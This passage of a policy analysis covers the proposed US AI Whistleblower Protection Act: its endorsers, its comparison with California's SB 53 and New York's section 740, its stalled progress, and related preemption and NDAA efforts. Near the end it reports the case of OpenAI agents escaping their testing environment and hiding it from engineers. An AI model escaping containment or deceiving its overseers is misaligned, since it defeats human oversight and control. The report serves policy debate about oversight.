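Coons's office listed six organizations that endorsed the bill at its introduction. ARI, Encode AI and the Center for AI Policy work on AI policy. The National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and The Anti-Fraud Coalition work on whistleblowing and fraud in many industries.

The AI groups mostly wanted the government to be better informed. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said it was vital for federal officials to have accurate information about AI's dangers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI made the argument closest to Carson's. He said that engineers and researchers are the first to spot dangerous vulnerabilities, and that the Act would get legitimate security concerns to regulators before harm occurred.

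Stephen Kohn, the National Whistleblower Center's chairman, put more emphasis on making AI companies accountable. Jacklyn DeMar of The Anti-Fraud Coalition was the only one to mention protecting investors, which is closer to her organization's usual work than to the bioweapon example. The announcement didn't quote anyone from the Government Accountability Project.

The National Whistleblower Center has since made passing the Act a central priority. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, written for the center, compares AI workers with those in nuclear energy and aviation, who already have clear statutory protection. This comparison may be the most persuasive argument for a legislator who has no opinion about AI, because Congress would only be repeating what it has done for other hazardous industries.

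The Center for AI Policy has shut down. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames hiring mistakes and funders who prefer research to advocacy.

### The June 2025 letter

On June 10, 2025, ARI and 21 other groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill. They asked him to prioritize its passage and did not request any changes to the text.

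The coalition was much broader than the original six. It included:

- digital-rights and consumer groups, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, Public Knowledge and the National Consumers League;
- labor organizations, such as the National Employment Law Project and Working Partnerships USA;
- youth groups, such as Young People's Alliance and the Design It For Us Coalition;
- groups that support whistleblowers, such as The Signals Network and Psst.org.

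Five of the six original endorsers signed, all except the Center for AI Policy. No AI developer or technology trade association did.

The groups made the same argument as Carson but gave a little more history. In passages that Grassley's office quoted, they wrote that insiders, "rather than regulators," had consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies, often when the conduct was dangerous but not yet illegal. They mentioned engineers who had exposed AI models released without proper safeguards and former staff who had revealed data on harms to young people. *Tech Safety Groups Urge Congress to Pass the AI Whistleblower Bill* (Lee, 2025) also quotes their view that whistleblowers are necessary for congressional oversight.

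The letter is good evidence that the bill appeals to people who disagree about much else in technology policy, but it adds little evidence that the bill would work.

### What AI companies have said

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have taken a public position on the Act. Google, Meta, Microsoft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and NetChoice are not on its lists of endorsers, but that does not mean they oppose it. A company may see no reason to comment on a bill that is not close to a vote, or may prefer to share its views privately with congressional staff. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry pushback in June 2025, though they warned that opponents might still appear.

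Companies and investors have said more about California's legislation. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the state's AI safety law, it listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the things the law would require. Bullock and Arnold report that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, whom they describe as libertarian-minded and focused on innovation, reacted favorably to AI whistleblower bills such as SB 53. Casado's reaction is more surprising than Ball's because his firm helps fund Leading the Future.

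None of these people was commenting on the federal Act, which differs from SB 53 in important ways. Gantt explains that SB 53 covers only employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The Act would cover employees and contractors at any company. Gantt gives the example of a worker who discovers that a chatbot makes users emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. That probably falls short of the "catastrophic risk" that SB 53 requires, but it could well be a substantial danger to public health under the Act. A company could therefore sincerely support the California law and still think the federal bill goes too far. Casado and Ball were also reacting to a version of SB 53 that predated the late amendments Winshell described.

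One critic doubts Anthropic's support for whistleblowers. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, relays the critic's allegations that the company used explicit gag clauses in employee agreements and lobbied against whistleblower protections in earlier AI legislation. The allegations do not concern the Act.

### Trade secrets and company promises

The most serious objection to a law like this one is that it could expose trade secrets, and the Act's supporters have raised it themselves. An AI company's most valuable property is information, and a resentful employee could leak some of it and claim to be reporting a safety problem. Bullock and Arnold think the Act's limits on who can receive a report address this risk, and Gantt also thinks the bill protects employers' legitimate interests.

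Those limits address most of the objection. Some risk remains, because a worker could report to any member of Congress, and congressional offices sometimes leak. But a tester can usually explain that a model helps people make biological weapons without handing over its weights or training method.

Bullock and Arnold also argue that the Act would cost companies very little. It would not make them run tests, file paperwork or delay a product, and they could comply simply by not retaliating. This is nearly right but omits the cost of disputes. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report first, and the company would then have to defend an ordinary dismissal under rules that favor the worker, the same rules that already apply to employers in aviation.

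A company might argue that it doesn't need a statute because its own policy already forbids retaliation, as OpenAI's does. California now requires such protection for some workers. SB 53 forbids employers to use policies or contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports.

The dispute over OpenAI's safety executive shows the limits of a voluntary policy. When OpenAI fired her, it had already promised in writing not to retaliate, and it maintains that the firing was not retaliation. Under a company policy, the employer accused of retaliation can also decide whether it happened. Under the Act, she could have asked the Labor Department, and then a jury, to decide.

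## What Congress has done with the bill since June 2025

Congress has done very little with the Act, though it has sponsors from both parties. Grassley introduced S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it the same day to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which Cassidy chairs. H.R. 3460 went to the House Education and Workforce Committee. A bill normally needs a committee's approval before the full chamber votes on it, and the chair largely decides which bills the committee takes up. In June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 1792* (2026) still listed the referral as the only action on the Senate bill. There is no sign that either committee has held a hearing or a vote since.

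By then, six senators had cosponsored Grassley's bill. Coons, Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Brian Schatz of Hawaii were original cosponsors, and a Michigan Democrat signed on later. Legisletter counted 258 days after that without a new cosponsor. Only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored the bill. Cassidy, whom ARI and 21 other groups had asked a year earlier to prioritize it, had not. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House companion bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

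Most bills never leave committee, so the delay does not prove that anyone opposes this one. The bill has also had a lot of competition. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Legisletter lists only one organization as lobbying on S. 1792, the Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for business software companies, with eight filings. Lobbying filings do not show which side a group took.

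### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

Obernolte also wants Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws, which sets him against many of the Act's supporters. An attempt at preemption had already failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By the end of the year, supporters of preemption were trying to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defense policy bill. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so members often attach unrelated measures that would struggle to pass on their own.

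In Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), the National Whistleblower Center, nine other organizations and seven individuals, including Kokotajlo, asked congressional leaders to reject preemption. They argued that it would hurt whistleblowers in three ways:

1. State AI laws define some of the misconduct that workers can report, so there would be less to report.
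2. State whistleblower statutes, and the public-policy doctrine that 47 states recognize, would be left protecting reports about laws that no longer existed.
3. Workers would lose the protection that California's SB 53 gives to reports of catastrophic risks that break no law.

The first two losses would be real but smaller than the signers suggested, because under section 1102.5 a California worker could still report a breach of any federal law or any surviving state law. The third loss would depend on whether the preemption clause covered the employment rules in an AI law as well as its safety rules.

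ARI promoted the letter but did not sign it. In *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*, MacKenzie cited an Institute for Family Studies poll in which Americans opposed adding preemption to the NDAA by three to one. More than 290 state lawmakers had also written to Congress to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

The signers supported the Act, but they feared that Congress might offer it in exchange for preemption of state AI laws, and they rejected that trade in advance. The Act covers only breaches of federal law, so overriding state laws would barely change its scope. This weakens one of the signers' reasons, which was that the Act could not reach its full potential without AI laws whose violations employees could report. That argument would be stronger if Congress extended the Act to state AI laws, as Gitau and colleagues propose.

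Their better reason is that a whistleblower needs someone who can act on the report. If states can no longer regulate a dangerous model and the federal government has not started to, there may be no one who can.

Congress finished that year's NDAA without the preemption clause.

### What California and New York already protect

Of the two most important state laws protecting AI whistleblowers, SB 53 was written for frontier AI companies, while section 740 of New York's Labor Law applies to private employers in every industry.

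| | SB 53 (California) | Section 740 (New York) | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees of frontier developers who work on critical safety risks | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic risks: over 50 people killed or injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | The same, plus national security, if the employer fails to respond appropriately |
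| Violations covered | Breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of any law or regulation | Breaches of federal law connected with AI |

If a safety tester found that a model could help someone poison 30 people, the harm would fall below the threshold in SB 53, California's AI law. SB 53 would then protect the tester's report only if the company had also broken that law's own rules. Section 740 would probably protect the report, and so would the Act if the company had done too little about the danger. An engineer who came across the same result while working on something else would have no claim under SB 53, regardless of how many lives were at risk. Winshell reported that the late amendments to SB 53 also weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

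Unlike the Act, SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report inside the company and to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct and single out New York as the exception, though Illinois also protects reports of danger. New York's law usually requires workers to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public agency, a step the Act would not require. AI workers can send reports through the New York attorney general's confidential portal, but any protection from being fired has to come from a statute such as section 740.

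### The Grassley-Coons amendment

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried to use the NDAA themselves. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists two amendments they submitted to S. 4784, the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The list does not give the amendments' subjects, but number 6115 appears to be the whistleblower measure. The Senate ordered both "to lie on the table," meaning they were available for a vote but nobody had called them up.

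Senators submitted 541 amendments that day alone. Most amendments to a defense bill never get a separate vote, but party leaders often gather uncontroversial ones into a package and pass them together. Joining such a package was probably this amendment's best chance of passing, and would also let the sponsors bypass Cassidy's committee.

Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the amendment's protections are "nearly identical" to the Act's. They also wrote that the amendment strengthens the federal approach by covering contractors as well as employees and by offering meaningful remedies. The Act already does both, and the same three writers had noted its coverage of contractors a month earlier, in their analysis with Gitau. They may have meant that the amendment improves on California's SB 53, since their remark about strengthening the federal approach comes just after a comparison with that law.

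In their view, the amendment also shares the Act's weaknesses on NDAs, unpaid outside testers and equity.

They called it the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, so the Senate had evidently not voted on the proposal by August 20. It is unclear whether the Senate has done so since, or whether the final defense bill includes the proposal. Negotiators from the two chambers can drop a provision the Senate has passed when they agree on a final text.

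### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft of a larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and they could owe up to $1 million a day for violating the safety rules. For three years, it would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

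The draft has its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues group it "to an extent" with the Act and the NDAA amendment as proposals that get most things right. These proposals hold workers to a standard of reasonable belief, protect reports made inside or outside the company, and stop employers from forcing workers to agree in advance to arbitration. But Sayidali and colleagues still consider the Act the strongest of the three and find the same gaps in the draft.

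The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) defines AI broadly, to include systems that learn from data, but its preemption clause may matter more to whistleblowers. Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, creating federal standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection that state attorneys general could still enforce. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

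Under the draft, a safety tester in San Francisco would probably lose SB 53's protection and get the federal version instead. That could be an improvement if the federal version covered more workers or smaller dangers. A tester in New York would probably keep section 740, because it does not specifically regulate AI. Tech Policy Press's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that the draft would preserve state laws of general applicability, such as those on privacy and civil rights, and state authority over how people deploy and use AI.

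ARI opposed the draft because it would preempt state laws. Carson called this a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. ARI also ran ads in Trahan's home state that week, asking her to reject any ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, also opposed preemption but praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk.

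Carson's objection is fair for laws about how companies build models, because states could not go beyond the federal rules for three years. It is weaker for the harms to families and communities that he also mentioned, because many of them come from how companies deploy AI, which states could still regulate. ARI's position was at least consistent with the letter it had promoted in December, whose signers refused to accept whistleblower protections in exchange for preemption. But it meant that ARI disagreed with the congressman who had introduced the House version of the Act.

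### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, House members introduced part of the draft as a separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that it would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, pushed for a September markup, in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems, he also wanted to add rules on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

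It is unclear whether the draft's whistleblower section survived in the FRONTIER Act. Even without that section, a law like the FRONTIER Act could make the AI Whistleblower Protection Act more useful. If Congress required safety audits, a company that falsified one would be breaking federal law. A worker who reported this under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would then not have to argue about whether the danger was substantial or the company's response appropriate.

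### Coxon's resignation and Carson's requests

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were moving too quickly without adequate safeguards. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman publicly agreed.

This changed the debate about how fast companies should develop AI, but there is little sign that it helped the Act. Coxon's case also doesn't show the problem the Act is meant to solve. The Act would protect workers whose employers punish them for warning the government or a manager, whereas Coxon chose to leave and then warned the public.

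In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) used the resignation to argue for more public oversight of what happens inside AI companies. His main example was the Hugging Face incident. Between May and July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to escape their testing environment, then tried to hide what they had done from the company's engineers. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, but OpenAI set the schedule and limits of their investigation.

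Carson asked Congress to require companies to report serious incidents, including those during internal training and testing, and to preserve the records. He also asked for independent auditors to have guaranteed, continuing access, in partnership with government examiners. His third request was for binding standards for high-risk internal evaluations, with more transparency about how companies use AI in their own research. Amodei and Altman had just agreed to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Carson welcomed this but doubted that oversight should depend on voluntary promises.

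Carson did not mention the Act or whistleblowers. This is somewhat surprising, since he had called whistleblowers an early warning system a year earlier, though it does not mean that ARI has dropped the bill. Mandatory reports and audits would give the government more information than occasional tips from employees. But a company can hide an incident that it is supposed to report, and its employees may be the only people who know. His proposals would therefore work better with the Act.

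### What happens in January 2027

S. 1792, H.R. 3460 and the FRONTIER Act will expire if the 119th Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027. The Great American AI Act was only a discussion draft in June, so its authors would have to introduce it in the new Congress anyway. If the defense bill becomes law with the Grassley-Coons protections in it, they will remain in force. Otherwise, the amendment will expire too.

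The Act's sponsors can introduce it again, but it will get a new number and new committee referrals, and it will have no cosponsors until senators sign on again. Grassley can reintroduce it himself because his term runs until January 2029. Blackburn, one of the bill's two Republican cosponsors, ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026 and may not be in the Senate to join him. Reintroducing the bill would at least let the sponsors fix the text before filing it, without having to persuade a committee to amend it.
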